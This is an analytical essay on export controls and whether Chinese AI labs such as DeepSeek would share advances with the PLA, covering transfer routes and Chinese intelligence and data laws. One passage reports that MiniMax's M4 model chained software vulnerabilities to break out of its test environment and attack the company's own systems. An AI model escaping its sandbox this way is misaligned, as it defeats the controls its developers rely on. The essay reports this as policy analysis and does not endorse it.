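# Would Chinese AI companies share military advances with the state, and what follows for export controls?

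## The argument that Chinese AI advances reach the military

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. One of the most common arguments for the restrictions is that whatever a civilian Chinese company achieves in AI will reach the Chinese military, whether or not the company wants it to, so selling the company chips amounts to helping the military. The Chinese company DeepSeek prompted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, to publish a version of this argument in January 2025.

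### DeepSeek and the basic terms

DeepSeek, based in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the best current level. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had set up some years before. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of some 400 billion (US$59 billion). Liang put in around 20 billion yuan of his own, which should keep him in charge of the company's direction, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China's national AI investment fund also took part, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). A second round followed in the autumn. The investors' joint vehicle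 holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among its members. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the round, which gives it a little over 1 percent of the company. The Chinese state therefore now has some money in DeepSeek, which had no outside investors when Amodei wrote.

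DeepSeek (2025) keeps a running list of its releases. V3 came out in December 2024, and R1, the model that made the company famous, came out in January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before answering. V3.2 followed in December 2025, a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the smaller V4.1-Flash that September. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). The latest model is an October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, which DeepSeek advertised as faster and less wordy than the previous version (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

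The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve military modernisation, and making military resources serve civilian development. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it, as DeepSeek has done with its main models. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exporters may send controlled goods only with a licence, which the department usually refuses.

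### Amodei's essay of January 2025

DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the training run for V3, and when R1 followed, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. The chip controls began to look useless or irrelevant, since a Chinese lab seemed to have come close to the American ones for so little money, but Amodei concluded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the case for stronger controls more urgent. He had already called for them three weeks earlier in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed he wrote with the former White House official Matt Pottinger.

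Most of Amodei's essay is about cost. Training with more compute steadily improves models, and engineering advances keep lowering the cost of any given level of quality, by about fourfold a year, he guesses. He put V3 roughly a factor of two behind the best American models, so it would be on trend if it cost an eighth of what American labs had paid a year before. Companies use the savings to train smarter models, spending as much as before or more.

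A lab's effective compute is its number of chips multiplied by the useful training it gets from each chip. DeepSeek's engineers increased the training per chip, but Amodei expected labs in both countries to adopt their methods soon. If every lab makes the same gain, the ratio of effective compute between an American and a Chinese lab is still the ratio of their chips. This seems right for relative position, but it is less reassuring if some military uses need only a fixed level of capability, because continued gains will eventually bring even a lab with few chips to that level. In that case, export controls only delay those uses. Amodei does not separate the two cases, though the military value of the controls depends heavily on which one describes war.

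Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and he thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. Amodei held that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

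Amodei made the military claim when describing a bipolar world, in which the United States and China both have powerful AI. Even at parity in AI, he wrote, China could probably direct "more talent, capital, and focus to military applications", and with its industrial base this might give it a commanding lead in everything. He did not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. In interviews they came across to him as "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". His concern was that they are "beholden to an authoritarian government" with a record of human rights violations and aggressive conduct abroad.

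### The five premises

That last sentence carries a lot of weight, and Amodei spends very little time on it. Set out in full, the argument needs at least these steps:

1. Leading AI will matter greatly in war. Amodei states this.
2. Chinese labs will reach leading AI if they get enough chips. Amodei states this too, and argues for it at length.
3. What the labs have, the Chinese military will get. Amodei leaves this implicit; "beholden" is as near as he comes.
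4. The same does not hold to the same degree in the United States, or the difference between the two countries favours China. Amodei states that China would probably put more into military uses. Whether American labs share less with their own military he does not discuss.
5. Chip controls can slow the Chinese labs at an acceptable cost. Amodei states that they can slow the labs and leaves most of the cost out.

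Amodei has since become more emphatic about AI's military importance. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to be the dominant source of a nation's military and economic power, and he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that nobody has specified what the lead is in. One country can have the best model while the other has better robots and more factories. A drone force also needs minerals, assembly lines, trained units and a way to get them to the fighting, and a country whose model scores well on benchmarks may still lack these. The first premise may therefore be true of AI that a military has built into its forces but not of a model on a server.

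The claim about chips has support from the Chinese side. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Liang as saying in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. Amodei rated the company's engineers highly, telling the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable lab in China.

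The third premise is a claim about institutions, not a judgement on the people at DeepSeek, so Amodei's kind words about them are consistent with it. Even a lab staffed by pacifists could lose its model to a state with the power to demand it. If the PLA had no way to use what it received, a lab of ardent nationalists might hand over everything without changing anything. Evidence about what Liang or the engineers want is relevant only so far as their wishes decide what happens, and Amodei holds that they don't.

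Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, later developed this premise in more detail than the company's chief executive had. It places Chinese labs under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and says the PLA already procures commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyber offence. It goes further in claiming that the CCP would have had "first access" to a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and chain together software vulnerabilities without human help, if a Chinese lab had been first to build one.

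An army that buys or downloads a published model gets what every other customer gets, and when the weights are open, the Pentagon can download them too. First access means that the state has a capability while nobody else does. Procurement records can support the claim that the army uses published models, but they provide little evidence about first access, a claim that Anthropic bases on the party's authority over the labs. Yet a breakthrough at DeepSeek would be as dangerous as one in a military laboratory only if the state had first access.

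The fourth premise, about the difference between the two countries, is easy to overlook because the argument sounds complete without it. If the American military absorbed American AI as fast as the PLA absorbed Chinese AI, parity between the labs would mean rough parity between the forces, at least in what AI adds to them. Someone could still want chip controls, but the reason would be to gain American superiority rather than to avoid falling behind. Amodei has not claimed that American labs keep their distance from defence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wants a coalition of democracies to secure enough AI-powered drones and classified compute for their common defence. His worry, then, rests partly on a factual claim about which military uses AI more effectively and partly on a judgement about which government one would trust with it.

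In a footnote, Amodei says that export controls aim to prevent military dominance and that China should still enjoy the benefits of AI in science, medicine and everyday life. But the same chips can help design both drugs and missiles, so a rule that keeps millions of them out of China also keeps them from its hospitals. The essay does not explain how the policy would preserve the civilian benefits. Critics also warn that scarcity will push China to build a better chip industry of its own. Anthropic replies that there is little sign of this so far, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Bauschard, drawing on a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, adds that if Chinese leaders believed an American lead was about to become permanent, they might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort itself before that happened.

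### Who is making the argument, and how it has aged

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and chip controls that hurt DeepSeek help his company, Anthropic, whether or not the PLA ever uses a DeepSeek model. In January 2025 he wrote that export controls are not a way to duck competition and that he was leaving aside whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University as saying that Amodei wants restrictions to protect his company's advantage against cheaper Chinese open models. Global Times has its own interest in the dispute, but the evidence of Amodei's commercial interest does not depend on it. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written from the United States, observes that Anthropic is winning the AI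 race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This commercial interest does not refute any premise of Amodei's argument, but it would give him a reason to make the argument even if it were wrong, so the fact that he makes it is weak evidence that it is right.

Amodei's figures from January 2025 are now out of date. He relied on reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and judged this to be within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He inferred that some of the chips were probably smuggled, while noting Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. He also argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He forecast AI smarter than almost everyone by 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he wrote that another year or two of scaling would probably bring it, which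 moves the date to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. The gap between models is much less dramatic, with the best Chinese models trailing by several months or more according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If chips decided nearly everything, as was argued in 2025, one might have expected a longer lag. Anthropic attributes the shorter one to smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China and large-scale distillation of American models. If that is right, the controls have gaps but the premise that chips are decisive survives, though it is weaker than Amodei made it if Chinese labs owe more of their position to their own engineering.

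### His current position

Amodei still opposes selling chips to China, which he compared in January 2026 to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. The headline of eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* refers to that comparison. His company has also kept its position. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most important factor within American control that could let the CCP close the gap.

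Amodei now wants to use the American lead to make time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He argued that American companies could slow only by as much as they were ahead, or Chinese projects would overtake them, so a longer lead gives them more time for caution. He asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry responded that the essay proved an American drive for technological hegemony, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In his most recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wants the United States to seek coordination with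 China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

This gives Amodei a reason for chip controls that would stand even if no Chinese lab ever passed anything to the PLA, since it concerns who reaches dangerous capabilities first and how carefully. He also still gives the military reason. In a passage from September that Bauschard quotes, he warns that "CCP-associated projects" with a lead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. In January 2025 he had distinguished the curious researchers from the government they answer to. The newer phrase treats lab and party as one, so it assumes the step from lab to party that the third premise has to establish.

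## What counts as sharing an advance with the state

The Chinese military can get a lab's technology when an officer downloads a model the lab has posted online, or when the lab's engineers spend a year fitting the model to a military command system. People call both of these sharing, though they are evidence of very different things about the lab. The premise that the military will get what the labs have could be true in one sense and false in the other, so testing it requires asking what reaches the military and by which route.

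### Models, know-how and findings

A finished model consists of a file of trained parameters, called weights, and the code to run them. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, strip out its safeguards and adapt it. Adapting a model costs fairly little. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* explains that a common method, low-rank adaptation, adds small matrices to the model's existing layers and trains only those, so an army can teach a model its own terminology without repeating the original training run. A customer who can use the model only through the developer's website or API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests) has much less control, because the developer can monitor the requests and close the account.

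Know-how is the knowledge a lab needs to build the next model, such as how to choose and clean the data, how to keep thousands of chips working together, and which training tricks fail. Some of it is in code and internal documents, and some is only in people's heads. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) notes that AI companies have strong incentives to guard training know-how, infrastructure design and data composition as trade secrets. Some publish a fair amount anyway. When the Chinese lab MiniMax launched its M4 model in December 2026, it described a design that cuts one of the main memory requirements for running a model by three quarters, and a training scheme that merges specialist models from 28 domains. An army would need many chips and experienced engineers to do much with this information.

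A finding is a single result, such as an unpatched flaw in widely used software or a way to break a cipher. It can fit in an email, and it may lose most of its value once somebody fixes the flaw. In November 2026 MiniMax published attacks that its internal model MIM had found on several encryption schemes. The attack code is public but the model is not, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site. MiniMax stressed that the schemes were competition and research designs, not standards such as AES or RSA. Another lab might instead publish its model after first telling the state about the flaws it had found. China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities concern such flaws.

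### Six routes from lab to army

| Route | Must the lab know? | Must the lab agree? | What the PLA receives | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, then download | Only that it has published | To publication, not to military use | The finished model, as everyone else does | Military papers, tenders or equipment that name the model |
| Sale through an integrator | No, if the weights are open | No, if the weights are open; otherwise to the integrator's access | A working system built around the model | Contract awards; the integrator's product descriptions |
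| Direct contract or technical support | Yes | Yes | A tailored model, engineers' time and some know-how | Contracts in the lab's name, payments, staff on military projects |
| Compelled transfer | Yes | No, it only has to comply | Unpublished weights, methods, data or findings | The order itself, testimony, or military use of something unpublished |
| Staff moves and joint laboratories | Of a joint laboratory, yes; of a former employee's next job, no | To a joint laboratory, yes; to a resignation, no | Mostly know-how | Joint papers and patents, career histories |
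| Theft or infiltration by the state's services | No | No | Whatever the thief can copy | Forensic traces, defectors, leaked files |

A lab that publishes a model's weights can no longer track them. DeepSeek acknowledges this in a risk management policy published on 3 December 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company's control over how others use a model weakens once the weights are public, and the safeguards that run on its own servers do not come with them.

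An integrator is a contractor that builds someone else's model into a system for a customer such as the PLA. If the model's weights are open, the integrator needs nothing from the lab that developed it. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and private firms won most of the contracts. These documents show that the PLA wanted the tools and that contractors worked on them, but establishing DeepSeek's role would require knowing whether it had any dealings with the contractors. To use a closed model, an integrator needs an account, a licence or a private installation. The lab could then ask the integrator who the end user is, which makes it harder for the lab to defend itself by saying it didn't know.

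Technical support belongs under the direct route only when the lab knows that it is serving the military, because an engineer who answers a question on a public forum may be helping a PLA programmer unknowingly. Reuters (2025) reported in June that a US official had claimed DeepSeek aids China's military. "Aids" could mean only that the military downloaded a DeepSeek model, so the claim is evidence for the direct route to the extent that contracts, payments or named staff support it.

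Compelled transfer means a company hands over unpublished technology because the state requires it. This is the hardest route to observe, because a secret order leaves no public record and everyone involved has reason to keep quiet, so finding no cases is only weak evidence that there are none. A lab that expects an order may also offer its technology before the order comes, and an outsider could hardly tell this from willing sharing. It also matters which part of the Chinese state receives the technology. A regulator that tests a model before release sees it early, but the army benefits only if the regulator passes it on.

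Unwritten know-how spreads when staff change employers or work in joint laboratories. Luong notes that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began as a spin-off of Tsinghua University and has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. A university connection like this shows that a channel exists, but further evidence is needed to show that anything military has passed through it, such as a paper that lab employees wrote with PLA officers, or an engineer who left the lab for a PLA institute and continued working on the same problem.

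Chinese intelligence services could steal an advance from a Chinese lab by copying files from its servers or recruiting an employee, though people usually think of them as stealing from foreigners. A lab determined to refuse the army would therefore still need security good enough to keep out its own government, and few companies anywhere plan for that.

Only a direct contract and a joint military laboratory require the lab to agree to work with the army. On the other routes, a lab's wishes still affect whether it publishes, how carefully it guards its methods, and how much it helps officials who have demanded its weights to get them working. But a lab's reluctance is little protection if the state has several routes that don't require its consent.

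### A PLA unit with downloaded DeepSeek weights

Suppose a PLA unit downloads DeepSeek's weights, copies them to a disk and installs them on a network with no internet connection. A unit could have military reasons to do this. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese military researchers value models that can run close to where the data comes in, because jamming can cut a unit off from distant servers.

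DeepSeek would receive no record of this use, learn nothing from the unit's questions, and have no way to switch the model off. The route is open release and the content is a finished model. In one sense DeepSeek has shared its work with the PLA, but only in the way it has shared it with anyone else who can download the model, such as a hospital in Brazil.

At least one DeepSeek licence barred use of the model "For military use in any way", according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. DeepSeek now releases its weights mostly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This standard licence doesn't restrict the purpose of use, so military use by the PLA would not in itself breach it. Developers' preference for a short licence they already know is a simpler explanation for the change than a friendlier attitude to the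 PLA, especially as the MIT licence gives every other army the same permission.

Small changes to the example would change its classification. If the unit had bought the installation from a contractor, the route would be an integrator. If DeepSeek had sent someone at the unit's request to fit the model to the unit's chips, that would be direct support. A photograph of the unit's screen showing DeepSeek's name would look the same in all three cases.

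### ChatBIT and Meta's Llama

In a real case of this kind, six Chinese researchers in 2024 described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta. In a Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) traced the researchers to three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions, and they hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulated training and command.

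Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and it told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised. But the Jamestown Foundation calls such restrictions "paper tigers", and Meta had few ways to enforce its ban because anyone could download the weights.

If a PLA tender or a military paper names a DeepSeek model, that shows that the army finds the model useful, or hopes to, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek wanted. Similarly, nobody concludes from ChatBIT that Meta is loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. It is fair to object that DeepSeek, unlike Meta, is in China and subject to Chinese law. But that argument is based on law and location, and the evidence of military use adds little to it.

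Within days of the Reuters report, Meta was letting American military contractors use Llama. Fortune (2024) remarked that the Chinese researchers had done much the same thing without permission. Both militaries could get the model, though Meta had consented only to American use.

The case is weaker evidence of how much the PLA gained. The ChatBIT paper reported that the model beat some others that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but did not explain how performance was defined or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service. It was trained on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". The Jamestown Foundation is more impressed. It identifies the rival model as Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, and notes that ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research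 Laboratory while Vicuna did not. But the main comparison used BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely a text matches a reference answer, and a high score does not show that a model can produce intelligence a commander could rely on.

There were other projects like ChatBIT. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In their simulation, the combination raised the reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. A team from the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. These are research papers, and a better score in a simulator may not carry over to a real aircraft. But they show that the defence industry was working with downloaded American model weights before DeepSeek became famous.

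### Open weights, private methods

A lab that publishes its weights may withhold much of what it used to make them. Luong distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release code and training data. Most Chinese models that people call open are only open-weight.

DeepSeek is somewhere in between. It publishes technical papers along with its weights, and says it trained the base version of V3 on plain web pages and e-books. But the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on what they disclose, gives it 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

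With the weights, the PLA can run the model, adapt it and distil it. DeepSeek itself distilled R1's style of reasoning into smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Someone can therefore learn some know-how from published weights, including the model's architecture, but not how to build its successor. If the PLA obtained DeepSeek's data pipeline or its record of failed experiments, that would be a separate transfer, and the publication of the weights would not be evidence for or against it.

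MiniMax reversed this order with M4. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, it described many of its methods at launch but held back the weights until it and outside testers had finished their safety evaluations. Classifying a lab as simply open or closed is therefore too coarse, because it can share its model but not its methods, or the reverse, and can handle its dangerous findings differently from both.

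### Does open release settle the matter?

Someone who favours chip controls may find most of these distinctions irrelevant. DeepSeek buys chips, trains a model on them and publishes it, and the PLA downloads it without anyone having to order the company to share it or steal it. On this view the third premise is trivially true, and it doesn't matter whether a company is willing to help the army. Amodei could have argued this way in January 2025, but, as the programmer Simon Willison noticed at the time, he never mentioned that DeepSeek releases open weights.

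This is correct for models that a lab actually publishes. It also relies on fewer assumptions than the argument about an authoritarian government, because it requires no claim about Chinese law or anybody's loyalty. But it isn't enough to support the chip argument. Every other army can download the model too, so Chinese forces gain an advantage over American ones only if they put the same file to better use, and that depends more on the two militaries than on the lab.

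The PLA also gains from any one open release only to the extent that the model is better than the next best open one. Without DeepSeek's latest model, it could have downloaded one from Z.ai or Moonshot. A policy that slowed all Chinese labs at once would make a larger difference, since the PLA's fallback might then be an American open model. But if open release is the danger, American companies that publish weights create it too, as when PLA-linked researchers built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama.

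More importantly, the argument covers only what labs publish, and some of the most dangerous material is unpublished. MiniMax says that M4 found numerous serious and previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and that it could chain vulnerabilities together to break out of its test environment and attack the company's own systems. The company weakened some of these abilities in the public version. It will provide them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions", according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. MiniMax is therefore setting up a tier of access that gives some domestic institutions a capability the rest of the world does not get, and a state that wanted first access would look there. Neither Ma nor TrustList reports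 whether military institutes can qualify, and the arrangement is not evidence that the PLA has the stronger version.

Early access matters even for a model that the lab later publishes. MiniMax hoped to finish its evaluations of M4 within weeks, and until then outsiders could use the model through the API but did not have its weights. A few weeks' lead would hardly change how an army runs its supply depots, but it could help a great deal in finding software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw until the defenders discover it, so a few weeks may be enough to break in and keep access.

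A downloaded model also comes without its developer's support. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, experts at a PLA artillery academy found R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They judged V3 a better fit, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced unstable or high-risk outputs, such as over-aggressive target assignments. An army can work on such faults alone or through contractors, but the people who trained the model would probably fix them faster, so a company's willingness to help makes a real difference.

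### If Chinese labs close their best models

The argument from open weights also depends on the labs continuing to publish their best models, and several have stopped. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, reports that Alibaba and Z.ai had launched new frontier models as closed products and that Tencent and Baidu were keeping their flagships closed. It attributes this to financial pressure, since Chinese labs have far less investment than American ones and it is hard to charge for a model that customers can download. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that later in the year Alibaba's top Qwen models were closed, while less capable ones were free to download.

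Baidu had earlier moved the other way, from a closed strategy to releasing the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people have predicted a government clampdown since January 2025, but the open releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and also for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts warn the rules may soon change, and China's draft controls on exporting AI technology could also restrict open releases.

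DeepSeek says it will stay with open weights, but its December policy makes publishing them conditional. It compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

- A model below the best open one can go out after the applicable safety evaluations.
- A model that matches or beats the best open one, but not the closed frontier, needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee with at least seven members.
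- At or above the closed frontier, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its evaluations show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

DeepSeek approves the online service and the weights separately, so the public may be able to use a model online while its weights stay in the company. Military use is not among the four risk areas, so a model could pass every test and still be useful to the PLA. If DeepSeek held back a model because it was too good at cyberattacks, that model would be just the kind a military wants. Liu adds that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

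If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, the PLA and everyone else would lose guaranteed access to a copy. The PLA might then get nothing better than the public has, or it might get a model that foreign militaries don't have, which can't happen under open release. The outcome would depend on what the company is willing to sell, how well it guards its servers, and what the state can order it to hand over.

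## What Chinese law can require of an AI company

If a Chinese official asks a lab for an unpublished model, several laws could apply, and they empower different officials. The police and the intelligence services can demand help in peacetime. Local governments can take property for the army once the state has ordered mobilisation. Since 2021, companies have also had to report flaws in their own software to a ministry without being asked.

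| Law | Who may demand | When | Stated penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017), Articles 7 and 14 | Intelligence bodies of the state security ministry, the police and the PLA | Whenever they are lawfully doing intelligence work | Detention or prosecution for "obstructing"; none stated for merely not helping |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Police and state security agencies | For national security or a criminal investigation, after internal approval | Fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan, and 10,000–100,000 for the managers responsible |
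| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025), Article 30 | Police and state security agencies | For national security or a criminal investigation | In the 2016 text, a fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan for serious or continued refusal |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (revised 2026) | Governments from county level up, at the armed forces' request | After a mobilisation decision, if stocks fall short | In the April 2026 draft, an order to comply, then compulsion and a possible fine |
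| Rules on software vulnerabilities (2021) | Industry ministry | Within 48 hours of learning of a flaw in the company's own product | Warning, then a fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan; more if the harm is severe |

None of these provisions mentions model weights or training methods, so how far they reach into a lab is a matter of interpretation.

### The National Intelligence Law

People who argue that Chinese companies must serve the state usually cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates it as a duty on every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 5 counts the military's intelligence bodies among those agencies, alongside those of the police and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's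 main civilian intelligence service. Military intelligence can therefore demand a company's help, but this law doesn't extend that power to military units that buy drones or plan supply routes.

Officials can also question people and examine their files (Article 16), and commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings (Article 17). The Counterespionage Law of 2014 already contained similar powers. Tanner was more worried that the new law obliges companies to help the state with its own intelligence gathering, whereas the older one obliged them to help stop foreign spies.

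"Support" could cover a copy of a lab's weights or a month of an engineer's time. The main limit is that the support has to serve intelligence work. A model that summarises intercepted messages or finds ways into foreign networks easily meets this condition, while one that steers drones is a weaker fit. But the law doesn't define intelligence work, and Tanner points out that Article 2 ties it to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which covers economic and technological matters and much else.

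### Two readings of Article 7

Tanner reads the article as an open-ended duty. The law does not explicitly allow anyone to refuse a demand. A company can complain if an agency exceeds its authority, but perhaps only to the agency itself. The law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging it in court.

Jeremy Daum, founder of the website China Law Translate, disagrees in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024). He finds no clear duty on companies to gather intelligence or actively share it, and no mechanism for enforcing Article 7. He also argues that the article's wording matters less than the Chinese state's power to pressure companies regardless of it.

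The wording supports Daum's view that companies need not volunteer what they have. "Support, assist, and cooperate" describes a response to someone else's work, and Article 14 would be largely redundant if companies already had to come forward without being asked. Neither article obliges DeepSeek to tell an intelligence agency that it has trained a better model.

The drafting history is less clear. A draft from May 2017 named "enterprises" and social "groups" among those who had to help, while the final version lists only "organizations", party and state organs, and citizens. This apparent concession may mean little, because a company is an organisation, and Tanner adds that officials could approach its employees as citizens. NCSC (2023), a summary by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, similarly warns that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms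 to assist intelligence efforts, though the law's wording hardly supports a stronger claim.

The two readings are hardest to separate when it comes to enforcement. If MSS officers visited a lab and asked for a copy of an unreleased model, Daum could point out that the law sets no penalty for declining. Tanner could reply that the law does punish people who "obstruct" intelligence work, with detention or prosecution, and never distinguishes obstruction from a failure to cooperate. A lawyer for the lab could argue that a polite refusal isn't obstruction, but the officers would be the first to decide whether it was, and the lawyer would have no obvious court in which to contest their decision in time.

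Daum's broader point is that the state's power matters more than the text. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* gives this some support, because it takes the law very seriously yet describes it as partly codifying "existing practice". If the agencies obtained help before 2017 without Article 7, they could presumably still obtain it if the article were repealed. The article is therefore weaker evidence than its critics suppose, since it may have added little, but for the same reason the gaps in it don't protect anyone.

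Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, an article mostly about mobilisation, observes that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the party, but that Beijing often uses national legislation to codify and streamline what local officials already do. On that view, the text of Article 14 is still a fair guide to what the state expects to be able to ask for. On either reading, a lab could not be very confident of keeping an unpublished model from a determined agency, but neither reading supports the claim that labs routinely pass on their advances.

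### Files and technical help

The Data Security Law gets less attention, although it describes a lab's assets better. DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". That includes model weights, training code, experiment logs and engineers' notes on what failed. Under Article 35, organisations must cooperate when the police or state security agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. This is probably the clearest peacetime legal route to unpublished weights, but it doesn't cover knowledge that nobody has recorded.

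Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law partly fills this gap by requiring network operators to give the same two sets of agencies "technical support and assistance", according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre. A lab that runs an online chatbot would almost certainly count as a network operator. An agency could therefore cite one law to get the file and the Cybersecurity Law to get an engineer who can make it work. Tanner expected in 2017 that using the Cybersecurity Law together with the Intelligence Law would burden companies more than either law alone, because it gave officials more specific authority over corporate networks, including proprietary code.

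Both powers have limits on paper. Agencies must go through "strict approval procedures" before they obtain data, though Article 35 gives the company no part in them. State bodies must keep commercial secrets confidential and may not illegally provide them to others (Article 38). Anyone can complain to the department in charge about a breach of the law (Article 12). Neither Article 35 nor Article 30 gives the PLA anything directly. If the police took a lab's weights in a fraud investigation and gave them to a missile institute, they would seem to be breaking the law. The transfer would be easier to justify if the MSS had taken the weights for national security.

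The National Security Law of 2015 does name the army. Its general duties, as listed in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020), include helping "relevant military organs" as well as the police and the state security agencies. This is a weak basis for demanding a particular model, because it is one line in a list that also includes keeping state secrets.

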